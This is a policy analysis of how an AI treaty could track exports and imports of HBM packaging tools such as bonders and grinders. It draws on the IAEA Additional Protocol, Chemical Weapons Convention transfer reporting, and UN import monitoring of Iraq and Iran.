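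The delay has several other causes. The panel said that member states and IAEA staff would each prefer the other to move first. Some governments may worry that a longer list would force them to change their laws. Mayhew warns that others could mistake the annexes for export controls, although the annexes don't restrict any sale. Annex II is based on an NSG list, and many IAEA members are outside the NSG, so an update could look like an attempt to impose the suppliers' latest rules on everyone else. Mayhew also thinks that the longer the procedure goes unused, the more political using it will seem.

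The IAEA published Revision 15 of the NSG's Trigger List guidelines and Revision 13 of its dual-use guidelines on 21 April 2026. The panel's summary includes ten kinds of equipment that the NSG had added to the Trigger List but that Annex II lacks, among them neutron detectors and heat exchangers for reactors, added in 1997, and special valves for enrichment plants, added in 2007. A state that exports any of these has no clear duty to tell the IAEA.

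Outdated entries also cause problems. The entry for reactor coolant pumps refers to an American engineering standard that has since changed. An exporter who follows it literally might leave out a pump built to the new standard, or report one that no longer belongs on the list. Mayhew thinks experts might also want to remove nuclear-grade graphite, which has become much easier to obtain. Export reports reveal less about the buyer when many firms can make the item.

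### Who would keep a list of packaging tools current

A frozen list would probably go out of date sooner for packaging equipment than for nuclear equipment. HBM dates only from 2013, so a list fixed in 1997 would have predated it by sixteen years. A list written today around thermocompression bonders could become less useful if memory makers move to hybrid bonding for taller stacks.

The nuclear record gives only limited support for letting a majority, rather than a consensus, change the list in an AI treaty. The NSG also needs consensus, among 48 governments, and it still changes its lists regularly. Its review of both lists between 2010 and 2013 led to 54 amendments. Unlike the Additional Protocol, the NSG has a routine for reopening its lists. Governments meet every year, and a Technical Experts Group advises on which entries to add, change or delete. VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*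 (2025) adds that the experts discuss removing items that have spread too widely to control. Such removals would matter for thinning tools, which almost any chipmaker might buy.

An AI treaty could include something similar, for example by requiring a technical review every year so that no state has to take the political step of asking for one. Annual reviews would not guarantee agreement. NSG participants are all exporters that have accepted the same guidelines, whereas the parties to an AI treaty would include rivals, and a government that expected a proposed entry on the list to expose its supply chain could block it at every meeting.

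Even the NSG's faster process is slow to change national export controls. The group posts preliminary updates on its website each year, according to an explanation by the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It sends a consolidated version to the IAEA every three years, and each government chooses whether to act on the yearly update or wait for the official text. WTTL's *Commerce Control List Nuclear Suppliers Group Update* describes an American rule that carried out changes from meetings in June 2019 and June 2022. According to Mondaq's *BIS Promulgates CCL Changes Based on Nuclear Supplier Group Commitments*, the amendments took effect on 18 August 2023, more than four years after the first meeting. An AI treaty could shorten this delay with a fixed deadline like the four months in Article 16.b, but only for changes that had already been agreed.

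Exporting states know the machines, and a small group of them could probably settle the list's technical details faster than a full treaty membership. But the Group of 77 states accepted the NSG's text only after making sure that the NSG could not change their commitments by changing its list, and importers of packaging tools might well ask for the same protection. One answer would be to let the exporters draft changes and have the treaty's governing body adopt them unless enough members object within a set period. Neither the NSG nor the IAEA works this way, so there is no nuclear precedent to judge it by.

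A voluntary scheme might seem easier to start with, especially while there is no AI treaty. The nuclear one did serve as a stepping stone. It gave hesitant states a way to let others go ahead in 1993, and four years later the negotiators had a list that the Board had already approved. But the IAEA was reforming safeguards throughout that period because of Iraq, and without that pressure the scheme might have led nowhere.

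It is much weaker as evidence that voluntary reporting can replace a legal duty. Goodman and Stern report that by 2022, 35 states and the European Union had committed to take part in the scheme, but few states had submitted reports. They think compulsory reporting under the Additional Protocol had largely taken its place, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean that states had lost interest. But in 1997 Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, had already pointed out that the scheme was voluntary and that not all states participated, and he looked forward to the Protocol making such reports binding. If declarations for packaging tools were voluntary, participating countries would also be asking their companies to reveal their customers while competitors elsewhere did not reveal theirs.

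Goodman and Stern suggest reviving the old scheme and updating its list as a possible path towards amending Annex II. The list has a separate amendment process, in which the Board can approve a change without first setting up a working group under Article 16.b. A voluntary scheme for bonders could likewise let governments try out definitions and correct them before they become law. They would have to do so early, though. The Board endorsed the nuclear list in 1993 for convenience only, and an almost unchanged version now defines what 144 states must report.

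## Chemical transfers, which both exporter and importer declare

Under the Additional Protocol, an importing state confirms a delivery only if the IAEA asks. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires both sides to report chemical transfers every year, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares the reports. Many of the chemicals have large civilian markets, as grinders and bonders do, so the Convention is a useful test of how an AI treaty might work if buyers had to report as well as sellers. The results have been poor, with the two governments' figures for a sizeable trade failing to match in about seven cases out of ten.

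### What each side reports

The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, or lists. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents and has the tightest controls because these chemicals have very few peaceful uses, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Companies often make the chemicals on the other two schedules, especially Schedule 3, in large quantities for ordinary industry. OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* gives the example of phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical that armies have used as a weapon and manufacturers use to make plastics. Triethanolamine, also on Schedule 3, is a starting material for a mustard gas and an ingredient in shampoo.

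By 31 March each year, member states report how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical they imported and exported in the previous calendar year, with a separate figure for each trading partner. The reporting threshold is 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical. For Schedule 2 it is 1 tonne, 100 kilograms or 1 kilogram, depending on the chemical. The thresholds apply to national totals, so a government has to add up small sales by different companies.

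These reports are much less detailed than the IAEA's export form. If ten companies in one country sell a Schedule 3 chemical to thirty customers in another, the OPCW receives one total from each government, without delivery addresses or shipping dates. It learns about some buyers of Schedule 2 chemicals separately, because a plant that produces, processes or consumes more than a set amount of such a chemical needs its own declaration. Inspectors may visit once the plant handles ten times that amount, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). For Schedule 3, states declare production but not consumption, so the OPCW may never learn which factory used an imported batch.

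Comparing the exporter's and importer's declarations also requires both states to be members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention bars trade in Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals with non-members, as the United Nations notes, but some Schedule 3 trade with them continues. In 2023, seven members exported Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-members, which had no duty to report what they received.

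### How often the reports disagree

The OPCW records a "transfer discrepancy" when the gap between the exporter's and the importer's figures is larger than the reporting threshold for that chemical. In an example from the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022), one state reports exporting 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and its partner reports importing 20. The 35-tonne gap exceeds the 30-tonne threshold, so the OPCW asks about it. If the exporter then corrects its figure to 35 tonnes, the gap falls to 15 and the OPCW no longer counts it as a discrepancy. A discrepancy also arises if one state reports a trade above the threshold and the other reports nothing.

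The table covers four years of trade in Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals between members. The 2017 figures come from the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019). The 2019 figures come from *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), a summary by the Stimson Center, an American think tank. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from the OPCW's annual reports (OPCW 2024, 2025).

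| Year of trade | Transfers above the threshold | Transfers with a discrepancy | Share | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 829 | 546 | 66% | 83 |
| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2022 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

A "transfer" here means all of one year's trade in one chemical between two countries. One misreported shipment can keep the two countries' totals for the year from matching, even if every other shipment was reported correctly, so the error rate for individual shipments may be much lower than 70 percent.

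OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2010* (2011) put the discrepancy rate at about 75 percent since the Convention came into force, and said this made it very difficult to monitor the data for signs of proliferation. The same report shows that many discrepancies came from missing declarations. In 2009, only one of the two states had declared anything for 275 of the 706 transfers above the threshold (39 percent). Of the 84 states with discrepancies that year, 21 had filed no trade figures.

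States do much better with Schedule 1 chemicals, for which they notify the OPCW of each transfer and also include it in their yearly declarations. They made only 39 such transfers in 2022 and 2023 combined, and both sides declared 37 of them. The sample is small, and the fact that both governments reported a transfer does not mean their quantities agreed. But these figures suggest that two-sided reporting can work when there are few shipments and officials handle each one separately.

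### Why the figures differ

Many of the causes of mismatched declarations in the OPCW's guidance are clerical. Officials mistype a number, report litres instead of kilograms, or confuse kilograms with tonnes. Some countries read "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half tonnes, and others as one thousand five hundred. The OPCW calls drafting errors one of the most frequent causes, although its guidance gives no figures for any cause.

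Other discrepancies arise because governments apply different rules to the same goods. Members don't have to declare a mixture that contains 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical, or of most Schedule 2 chemicals, but they may set a stricter limit. In one example, the exporting state counts mixtures above 10 percent and reports 25.8 tonnes, while the importing state uses the 30 percent limit and reports 21 tonnes. Both have followed the rules, but the 4.8-tonne gap is well over the 1-tonne threshold for that chemical. Some governments also apply the weight threshold to each company rather than to the country as a whole, which leaves out small traders.

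Timing and routes also cause discrepancies. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January can appear in the exporter's figures for one year and the importer's figures for the next, so the two sets of figures differ in both years. An exporting state may name a transit country as the destination. A government may also omit chemicals that move through a free port or free trade zone on its territory because it does not know about them.

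Officials also have to recognise the chemical. In one example, a mixture has its own registry number, separate from those of its two ingredients. The exporter reports 58 tonnes of the mixture, while the importer reports 22.6 tonnes of one ingredient and 35.4 tonnes of the other, which add up to 58. The OPCW ends up with three discrepancies, although the two governments agree about what was in the shipment.

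Customs codes could help with this. The OPCW has worked with the World Customs Organization to give the most traded chemicals their own codes. According to the OPCW, 33 chemicals received codes in 2017, and it proposed another 15 for 2022. But members had declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals by the end of 2023, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* from India's National Authority CWC. The 48 presumably account for much of the trade, but customs officers can't identify the rest by a code of their own.

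Members agreed on reporting guidelines in 2002 without defining "import" or "export". In 2008 they adopted voluntary guidelines that define both by the physical movement of the goods rather than by customs procedures. The discrepancy rate was 76 percent for trade in 2008 and 70 percent for trade in 2023, so the definitions seem to have helped only a little, perhaps because states are free to ignore them.

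### What the OPCW does about discrepancies

The OPCW writes to the governments concerned, which check their records and return a form on which they choose a cause from a list. If the cause is a typing error, the form serves as a correction to the original declaration. If it is a year-end shipment, the OPCW's staff deduct the quantity from the discrepancies in both years. Each discrepancy has its own code, so officials can discuss it without revealing confidential details of who traded what with whom. A government that finds no mistake can choose "not identified", which confirms its original figure. If both governments choose this, the discrepancy remains unexplained even though both have replied.

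The staff also try to improve the next round of reports. In 2010 they sent 84 requests to clarify discrepancies and ran six workshops for customs authorities. They also met 12 of the 17 states that had repeated discrepancies but filed no trade figures. At their annual meeting in 2024, officials from 128 member states were still discussing how best to resolve discrepancies (OPCW, 2025).

None of these reports describes a discrepancy that exposed a weapons programme. Some discrepancies may still have been deliberate. There are more than 500 each year, so a deliberate omission would be hard to tell apart from an error such as a misplaced decimal point.

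The OPCW got more from the same data by using them to look for undeclared plants. In late 2009 its staff began looking for states that had imported large amounts of a Schedule 2 chemical over five years but had declared no plant that used it and no re-exports. They approached six states. One investigated and found eight plants that it should have declared, and early in 2011 another found a plant that was subject to inspection. A third state found errors in its trade figures, according to the OPCW. Nobody had accused these plants of making weapons, but an AI treaty's verification body would be looking for undeclared plants. It could similarly compare the bonders delivered to a country with the packaging plants that country had declared. Exporters' reports alone might be enough for this, since the comparison does not depend on two governments' trade figures matching.

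### Which problems machines would avoid

Several causes of discrepancies would not apply to bonders and thinning tools. Governments would count machines, so they would have no litres, concentrations or tonnages to confuse. The report could list each machine separately by serial number. If the exporter listed a bonder in December and the importer listed the same serial number in January, the verification body could match the two entries without writing to anyone. Matching entries across reporting periods would matter more than it does for chemicals, because a quarterly scheme has four period ends a year at which shipments can be in transit.

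Even with serial numbers, the two governments could disagree about whether a machine belongs on the list. Suppose the treaty covered bonders that place chips with an error below some limit. The exporting government might rely on the toolmaker's specification and the importing government on the machine's performance in the factory, so only one might report it. A machine shipped in several crates could cause a problem like the one with the chemical mixture if one side reported a complete bonder and the other reported its modules.

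Transit trade would also remain a problem. A toolmaker might sell through a distributor in a third country, or keep machines in a free trade zone until a customer needed them. The exporter might then declare the distributor's country as the destination, while the buyer's government reported an import from that country or from the one where the machine was built. The serial number would at least link these entries to one bonder, if every government involved had filed a report. The treaty would also need rules for machines that cross a border for repair or demonstration and then return.

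Low volumes would make the remaining discrepancies easier to resolve. The OPCW can ignore a gap of 30 tonnes in a large chemical trade, but a verification body might need to explain a gap of one bonder. If reporting worked as well as it does for Schedule 1 chemicals, about one machine in twenty would lack a report from one side. For 200 bonders, that would be ten cases, which a small staff could investigate. Reporting on bonders would probably be less reliable, since governments have good reason to take particular care with nerve agents.

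### Whether importers should report routinely

Importers' reports can reveal sales that the exporter fails to declare. In both of the Schedule 1 transfers that only one side declared, that side was the receiving state. A system that relied on exporters' declarations would have missed both transfers. It would also miss a bonder bought from a country outside the treaty, which would have no duty to report the sale.

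Requiring states to report every import would also avoid revealing which shipments interest inspectors. The IAEA reveals this when it asks a state to confirm a delivery. If the report included the machine's address, the importing state would identify a place for inspectors to visit as soon as it filed. Under the Additional Protocol, it does so only when it confirms the delivery. A government that wanted to hide a purchase would have to file a false report rather than hope that nobody asked about it.

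A government running a secret packaging line would presumably be willing to file a false declaration that omits its tool imports. The verification body would then have only the exporter's report, which it would have had even if importers did not have to declare. The importer's failure to declare a transfer would be a useful warning only if such omissions were rare, and for chemicals they are common.

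Routine reporting would also create work for governments that have little to report. The European Community's 1992 objection would apply here too, because governments that do not license equipment imports might need new laws to collect the information from companies. Other governments might not file, as 21 states with chemical discrepancies did not in 2009, and the verification body would have to follow up with them.

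These burdens depend heavily on how many buyers a machine has. For bonders, routine import reports seem worthwhile, particularly if each report includes a serial number and an address. Thinning tools have so many buyers that reports from every importer could recreate much of the clutter that the OPCW has struggled with. For those tools, it may be better to follow the IAEA and ask importers only about shipments that raise questions.

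## Import monitoring of dual-use goods in Iraq and Iran

The Additional Protocol leaves out most dual-use machinery, but the UN Security Council has twice arranged for an international body to learn of such machinery before it reached a particular country. From 1996, Iraq and its suppliers both had to give notice of each sale. From 2016, most sales of listed goods to Iran needed approval. Both arrangements covered machines that, like bonders, have many uses, but each targeted only one country.

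### Who gave notice of sales to Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or long-range missiles. It made the IAEA responsible for the nuclear part of the ban and a new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), responsible for the rest. In October 1991 it asked both bodies and its sanctions committee to work out how to monitor future sales to Iraq, which took four years. The Council adopted the plan unanimously in March 1996, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996).

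The planners were preparing for a time when Iraq could trade freely again. While the embargo lasted, the sanctions committee had to authorise each sale. Afterwards, Iraq would be able to buy what it liked for permitted purposes, as long as the inspectors knew about the listed items. In *Resolution 1051 (1996)*, which approved the plan, the UN Security Council stated that the mechanism was a way for governments to provide timely information, not a licensing regime. At the meeting that adopted the resolution, one delegate argued that the mechanism would serve Iraq's interests because other countries and their companies would be more willing to trade with Iraq.

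The procedure itself is in an annex to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman* (1995). Suppose an Iraqi vaccine plant wanted to buy a foreign fermenter, a tank for growing microbes that could also produce a biological weapon. The sale would go through these steps:

1. Iraq files a form at the UN monitoring centre in Baghdad, which sends it to New York.
2. A joint unit of UNSCOM and the IAEA gives the sale its own number, and Iraq passes the number on to the seller.
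3. Before the fermenter leaves, the seller's government files a separate form with the joint unit. It names the supplier and the end user or consignee, describes the machine and gives the expected shipping date.

The shared number lets the joint unit match the two forms even if Iraq and the seller describe the fermenter differently. The OPCW has no such number for its chemical reports. An AI treaty could use the same method for bonders. A number assigned when the buyer places the order would be available immediately, whereas the toolmaker may not know the serial number until it has built the machine.

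The planners also anticipated goods that changed destination on the way. A seller might ship the fermenter to a third country and name Iraq as the buyer only after it had left. If the third country's government learned of this, it had to tell the joint unit. The same applied if someone redirected goods to Iraq from a bonded warehouse, which holds goods that have not formally entered the country. An AI treaty could easily copy this rule, but the rule works only if the transit government learns of the change.

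Iraq had a strong reason to report listed machines. If inspectors found one that it had failed to report, they would presume that Iraq had bought it for a banned purpose, and the machine would be subject to disposal. The Additional Protocol contains no such presumption.

### The lists of items

The mechanism's lists covered chemical, biological, missile and nuclear goods. UNSCOM's early lists described goods in generic terms that customs officers would have found hard to apply. With help from outside experts, UNSCOM rewrote them as a precise listing so that customs and control authorities would know what to report (United Nations, 1995).

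Iraq had to report every item on the lists, including those described only generically, while supplier governments had to report only the items identified specifically. This division seems sensible for packaging tools too. A toolmaker's government knows the bonder's model and how precisely it places a chip, so it could report every machine that meets a numerical limit. The importing government can more easily find out what the machine does in the factory, so it could report any machine that stacks memory for AI chips, whatever its specification.

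The lists were easier to change than the annexes to the Additional Protocol, because UNSCOM or the IAEA could amend its list after consulting interested states and notifying the Security Council. Even so, by October 1998 the lists had become a problem. UNSCOM (1998) gave the example of sulphur, a listed chemical of which Iraq held more than 2 million tonnes. The biological list included crop sprayers, which farmers all over the country used legitimately. Some items had also become easier to buy since 1991. UNSCOM was considering higher reporting thresholds for some goods and clearer definitions for others.

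Grinders could cause the same trouble under an AI treaty that crop sprayers caused UNSCOM in Iraq, because so many ordinary chipmakers use them. UNSCOM's list applied to only one country, which was under an embargo. A worldwide list would cover far more buyers and would need tighter definitions from the start.

### Checks at the place of use

Inspectors used the notifications to decide where to look. They could tag a machine when it arrived and check later that it was still in the same factory. A delivery to an unfamiliar address might lead them to a new plant. They could also compare Iraq's total purchases with what its civilian industry needed. If Iraq was buying too much, UNSCOM and the IAEA would first tell it to stop, then recommend that all other states make no new sales of those goods.

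Iraq had to keep the contract, shipping papers and letter of credit for each import, and copies had to accompany the goods from the border to the factory. UNSCOM and IAEA inspectors could go anywhere in the country without notice, and could have a shipment held unopened until they arrived. The designers of the monitoring mechanism noted that no other import or export control included such inspection rights.

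By October 1998, UNSCOM had tags on 159 pieces of equipment relevant to missiles, 518 to chemical weapons and 1,335 to biological weapons, about 2,000 in all. Five inspectors from five countries specialised in imports and mainly verified that dual-use goods had arrived as notified. They were a small part of the operation, in which the chemical team alone had ten inspectors and periodically visited 120 sites.

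In the six months to April 1997, inspectors visited sites holding several hundred pieces of dual-use equipment that Iraq had not declared, according to UNSCOM (1997). Factories had often given accurate information to the Iraqi agency that dealt with the inspectors, and the agency had then altered it. These findings show that an importing state's declarations may be unreliable without inspections. They do not show that suppliers had failed to report sales, because Iraq could have acquired much of the equipment before the mechanism began.

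Tags and cameras worked only while Iraq tolerated them. In late October 1997 it demanded that American inspectors leave, and monitoring stopped for more than three weeks. During that time Iraq moved important dual-use equipment out of view of UNSCOM's cameras. When the inspectors asked what had happened to it, the government replied that they did not need to know. UNSCOM (1998) found no direct evidence that Iraq had used the equipment for banned purposes, but it could not make up for the weeks of lost monitoring.

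### How many notices came in, and what suppliers missed

From October 1996 to October 1998, the joint unit received notice of about 190 sales, or about eight a month, according to the IAEA's *Sixth consolidated report of the Director General* (1998). Only seven involved items on the nuclear list. The total was low because Iraq was still under sanctions. In the six months to April 1998, most of the goods came in under the oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for civilian supplies.

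UNSCOM had difficulty managing even this small flow of imports. In April 1998 it reported that it would need significantly more resources to carry out its procedures in full, and it expected imports to grow rapidly once sanctions eased. Much of the effort went into checking machines on the ground, so the number of forms a treaty body could process would be a poor guide to how many bonders it could monitor.

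The record on suppliers is thinner. UNSCOM described supplier governments' cooperation as generally satisfactory, but said there was still "a lack of understanding" about what those governments had to report. It gave no count of missed notices. In 1997 it had complained that a few governments were ignoring its requests for information about Iraqi purchases from their companies, but those requests concerned how Iraq had built its earlier weapons programmes, not sales under the new mechanism.

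Confusion about reporting duties also arose outside Iraq. The UN asked governments to notify it of arms transfers to the Democratic Republic of the Congo. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that some suppliers did so while others were less forthcoming, and that the notices were often late or incomplete. It called for clearer rules on which state must report when a transfer passes through several intermediaries.

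The Iraqi mechanism soon lost the cooperation it depended on. UNSCOM withdrew its staff on 16 December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. Iraq stopped filing import notices after 15 December, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1999). The UN still learned about sales from suppliers' applications under the oil-for-food programme. The UN Office of the Iraq Programme registered these applications and passed them to the IAEA and to UNMOVIC, the inspectorate that replaced UNSCOM. Some then went to the sanctions committee.

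Assessments of the overall effort differ. UNMOVIC (2006) judged that import and export monitoring had provided "a high degree of confidence" that Iraq had not diverted dual-use goods to banned weapons. But UNMOVIC was assessing a system it had helped to run, and its judgement applies better to goods that entered through official channels than to goods that did not. GAO (2002), the audit agency of the US Congress, found that Iraq had made more than $6 billion from illegal oil sales between 1997 and 2001. Iraq used this money to buy prohibited items, which came in through numerous entry points, and suppliers willing to break the embargo were unlikely to ask their governments to report the sales.

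The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, compiled a list of sales of apparently dual-use goods. It could not determine whether the sales broke UN sanctions, because it lacked full technical specifications and did not know which exports the UN had approved. An inspector who found an unexplained bonder would have the same difficulty without knowing its exact model and seeing the original declarations.

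Those declarations might have to stay secret for a long time. Governments had supplied the notices about exports to Iraq in confidence, for UNSCOM and the IAEA only. When the Council closed UNMOVIC, it still had to settle how to treat these and other sensitive papers, according to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10*. Toolmakers would want a treaty to specify who would hold their sales records if the verification body closed.

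### Iran's procurement channel

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. It also created a "procurement channel" for Iran's purchases of nuclear and dual-use goods, which the Security Council made binding on all states through Resolution 2231. The channel covered both NSG lists, so it applied to many of the production machines that the Additional Protocol omits, including the winding machines that can make centrifuge rotors.

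The channel required permission in advance, unlike the Iraqi mechanism. If a company wanted to sell Iran a winding machine, its government had to send a proposal to the Security Council, naming the buyer and describing the machine. It also had to include a certificate, signed by an Iranian authority, stating the machine's use and location. A working group of the parties to the deal, coordinated by the European Union, then had 20 working days to consider the proposal. If nobody objected, the group recommended approval. After an objection, two members could refer the proposal to a higher commission, which had to decide by consensus.

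The recommendation then went to the Security Council and took effect unless the Council passed a resolution against it within five working days. Any permanent member could veto such a resolution, so the working group's recommendation was in practice very hard to overturn. Some goods for light-water reactors, the type least suited to producing weapons material, needed only a notification.

The IAEA had the right to visit the places where Iran used Trigger List items, but for dual-use items, Iran had to let the exporting state verify the end use, if necessary with experts supplied by the parties to the deal. A bonder is a dual-use machine, so under these rules the government of the toolmaker's country, rather than an international inspectorate, would check it. That government might know the machine well, but it would also have a commercial interest in the sale.

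Governments submitted only a few dozen proposals, and the reviewers approved most of them. The small number is hard to interpret because many foreign companies avoided Iran regardless of the rules, particularly after the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. The UN Secretary-General's reports on the resolution also mention suspected sales of dual-use goods that nobody had submitted for approval. As in Iraq, the system could review only the sales that governments submitted, and it relied on national authorities and intelligence to find the others.

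The channel ended in 2025. Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking the deal and triggered the return of earlier UN sanctions, which took effect in late September. Iran, Russia and China rejected the return of sanctions as legally invalid, but they held that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, which would have closed the channel anyway.

### Whether powerful states would accept the same reporting

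The Security Council imposed import monitoring on Iraq under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it give binding orders to deal with threats to peace. The same orders bound the supplier governments, so nobody had to persuade each one to join a treaty. Iran negotiated its procurement channel, but under heavy sanctions, and the other parties accepted no similar review of their own imports.

The Security Council could not impose import monitoring on the United States or China, because each can veto its resolutions. Both would have to consent to an AI treaty, and both would be among the countries under scrutiny. Supplier governments had little to lose by reporting a fermenter sold to Iraq, but under an AI treaty they would be disclosing purchases by their toolmakers' most important customers.

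Powerful states accept some reciprocal trade reporting. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires both the United States and China to declare their imports and exports of listed chemicals. But a yearly national total for phosgene reveals much less than an address and serial number for every new bonder, which a rival could use to work out where a chipmaker was expanding and roughly by how much. A state might still agree to report this if it expected to learn as much about its rival as it revealed, and if it trusted the verification body to keep the details secret.

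Advance notice would probably be harder for buyers to accept than a report after shipment. Someone who learned of an order early could press the supplier government to stop it, and buyers would worry about that even if the treaty gave nobody a veto. Quarterly reports like those under the Additional Protocol would avoid this problem, but inspectors could no longer count on tagging a bonder when it arrived, and the buyer would have some months to move it.

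Negotiators are even less likely to accept the presumption of guilt. A missing report was damning in Iraq because the Council had already found that the country had concealed weapons programmes. The OPCW's experience suggests that many missing reports between ordinary treaty members would be mistakes. A treaty could instead require the importing state to explain an unreported machine and let inspectors see it within a fixed time.

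Inspection rights are likely to be the main obstacle. UNSCOM could in principle go anywhere without notice, whereas complementary access under the Additional Protocol is much narrower. Even Iraq, defeated and under sanctions, repeatedly blocked inspectors, and the United States and China seem very unlikely to grant them more access than Iraq did. Both might accept visits limited to factories that exporters had named as destinations for listed machines. Such visits could confirm that a reported bonder was at the named factory, but they would miss most undeclared equipment of the kind UNSCOM found by searching other sites.

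A reciprocal treaty would probably achieve less than monitoring did in Iraq, where trade notices were combined with unusually strong inspection rights. The system used for Iran, in which the exporting state does the checks, would not replace those rights well. A Chinese factory might object to inspectors from a close American ally, and an American factory might object to inspectors from China, so the verification body would have to do the checks itself.

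One advantage of reciprocal reporting is that it can continue in part after a party leaves the treaty. Iraq could stop filing import notices at any time, but it could not cancel its suppliers' reporting duties. Likewise, if a country left an AI treaty, the remaining members could still report the bonders they sold to it. The verification body would lose access to the country's factories but would still know how many bonders the country had received, as long as it had to buy them from members.

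## Who exports packaging tools, and what governments already record

About a dozen companies make most of the world's bonders and thinning tools, so a treaty would need declarations from fairly few governments. Those governments already have customs records of the sales. Their licensing files contain much less, because an ordinary bonder usually needs no export licence.

### The companies and where they build

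| Company | Tools | Headquarters | Main places of manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanmi Semiconductor | Thermocompression bonders | South Korea | South Korea |
| SEMES (part of Samsung) | Thermocompression bonders | South Korea | South Korea |
| Hanwha Semitech | Thermocompression bonders | South Korea | South Korea |
| ASMPT | Thermocompression and hybrid bonders | Singapore | Singapore, Malaysia, China |
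| Kulicke & Soffa | Thermocompression bonders | Singapore | Singapore |
| Besi | Hybrid and thermocompression bonders | Netherlands | Malaysia, with other plants in Asia and Europe |
| EV Group | Hybrid bonders for whole wafers | Austria | Austria |
| SUSS MicroTec | Hybrid bonders | Germany | Germany, Taiwan |
| Tokyo Electron | Bonders for whole wafers | Japan | Japan |
| DISCO | Grinders and polishers | Japan | Japan |
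| Tokyo Seimitsu | Grinders | Japan | Japan |
| Applied Materials | Chemical-mechanical polishers | United States | United States, Singapore |

Where a company builds its machines matters more than where it is headquartered, because the state a machine ships from must declare the export. Besi is Dutch but builds many of its machines in Malaysia. If it shipped a hybrid bonder from there to Taiwan, Malaysia would have to report the export. If the Netherlands had joined the treaty but Malaysia had not, the verification body would not learn of the shipment.

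Market shares are much less certain than locations. Industry estimates generally give Hanmi more than half of the market for thermocompression bonders used in HBM. Hanmi has claimed about 90 percent of a narrower market, the machines that build twelve-layer stacks of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. Press profiles usually put DISCO's share of world sales of grinders and of the saws that cut wafers into chips at 70 to 80 percent. All these figures depend on how the market is defined, and most come from the companies or from paid studies that few outsiders can check. The market for hybrid bonders is still small enough that one large order can change the ranking of suppliers.

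Even these rough shares are enough to identify South Korea and Japan as the governments the scheme needs most. The verification body would miss most exported thermocompression bonders without South Korea and most grinders without Japan. SK hynix and Samsung also make much of the world's HBM in South Korea, where they can buy bonders from local firms with no export to declare.

In March 2026 the Korean toolmaker Hanmi displayed its bonders in Shanghai and said that Chinese and Taiwanese foundries had requested its tools. This is the company's own statement, and the requests may not have led to orders. Still, Hanmi was openly looking for buyers in China for the kind of machine that treaty members would want to track. China also has its own bonder and grinder makers, which are smaller but growing.

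### Which sales need a licence

American export rules can apply to Korean and Dutch machines because the United States claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology. The US Commerce Control List sorts chip-making equipment into numbered entries. Entry 3B001 covers much of the equipment that builds circuits on a wafer, such as advanced lithography, etching and film-coating machines, many of which need a licence for export to China. In December 2024 the Commerce Department added entries 3B993 and 3B994, which cover other similar equipment. None of the three entries is aimed at bonders or thinning tools.

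Those tools mostly belong in 3B991, a much older entry. It includes certain bonders that place chips to within 10 micrometres, and equipment for working on the backs of wafers thinner than 100 micrometres. HBM production is well inside both limits, with placement errors under 2 micrometres and memory layers under 50 micrometres thick. But the bonder must be designed for "hybrid integrated circuits", an old term for several circuits joined into one unit, and an exporter could dispute whether a memory stack is one. The phrase "especially designed or prepared" causes the same difficulty for nuclear goods.

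A listed item does not always need a licence. Exporters need one to send a 3B991 machine to a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, but generally not to China, Taiwan or South Korea.

Whether a machine needs an American licence can also depend on the buyer. In December 2024 the Commerce Department added 140 names to its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies and organisations. It also gave sixteen listed entities a marking called Footnote 5, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. A machine built abroad by a foreign company can need an American licence if American technology or software played a part in making it and the seller knows that one of the sixteen is a party to the sale. This rule covers most of 3B991, so it can apply to an ordinary bonder. It exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own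 controls, but not exports from South Korea, Singapore or Malaysia.

Under the same package, American export rules cover certain foreign chip-making equipment headed for advanced production if it contains any American content, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. The usual threshold is 25 percent of a machine's value. The United States also restricts supplies to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but it has largely exempted plants that only assemble, test or package them.

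The other supplier states mainly control equipment for the same early stages of production. Japan added 23 types of chip-making equipment to its controls in 2023, for cleaning, film coating, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection. Dutch national controls cover lithography and some coating and measuring machines. The EU's common list and South Korea's list largely follow an international list that has no entry for thermocompression or hybrid bonders. Singapore and Malaysia keep similar lists. All these governments can stop a sale if they learn that the goods are for a weapons programme, but that power does not produce routine records.

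Suppose Hanmi sells six bonders to a packaging company in Taiwan. Neither South Korea nor the United States would normally require a licence. The same is probably true if the buyer is a civilian packaging company in China that is not on any blacklist. If the buyer is one of the sixteen Footnote 5 entities, Hanmi would probably need a US licence, and the US government would then have a record of the sale. So licence records exist mainly for buyers that already worry the US government, and not for the rest of the market, which includes nearly all trade between Asian allies.

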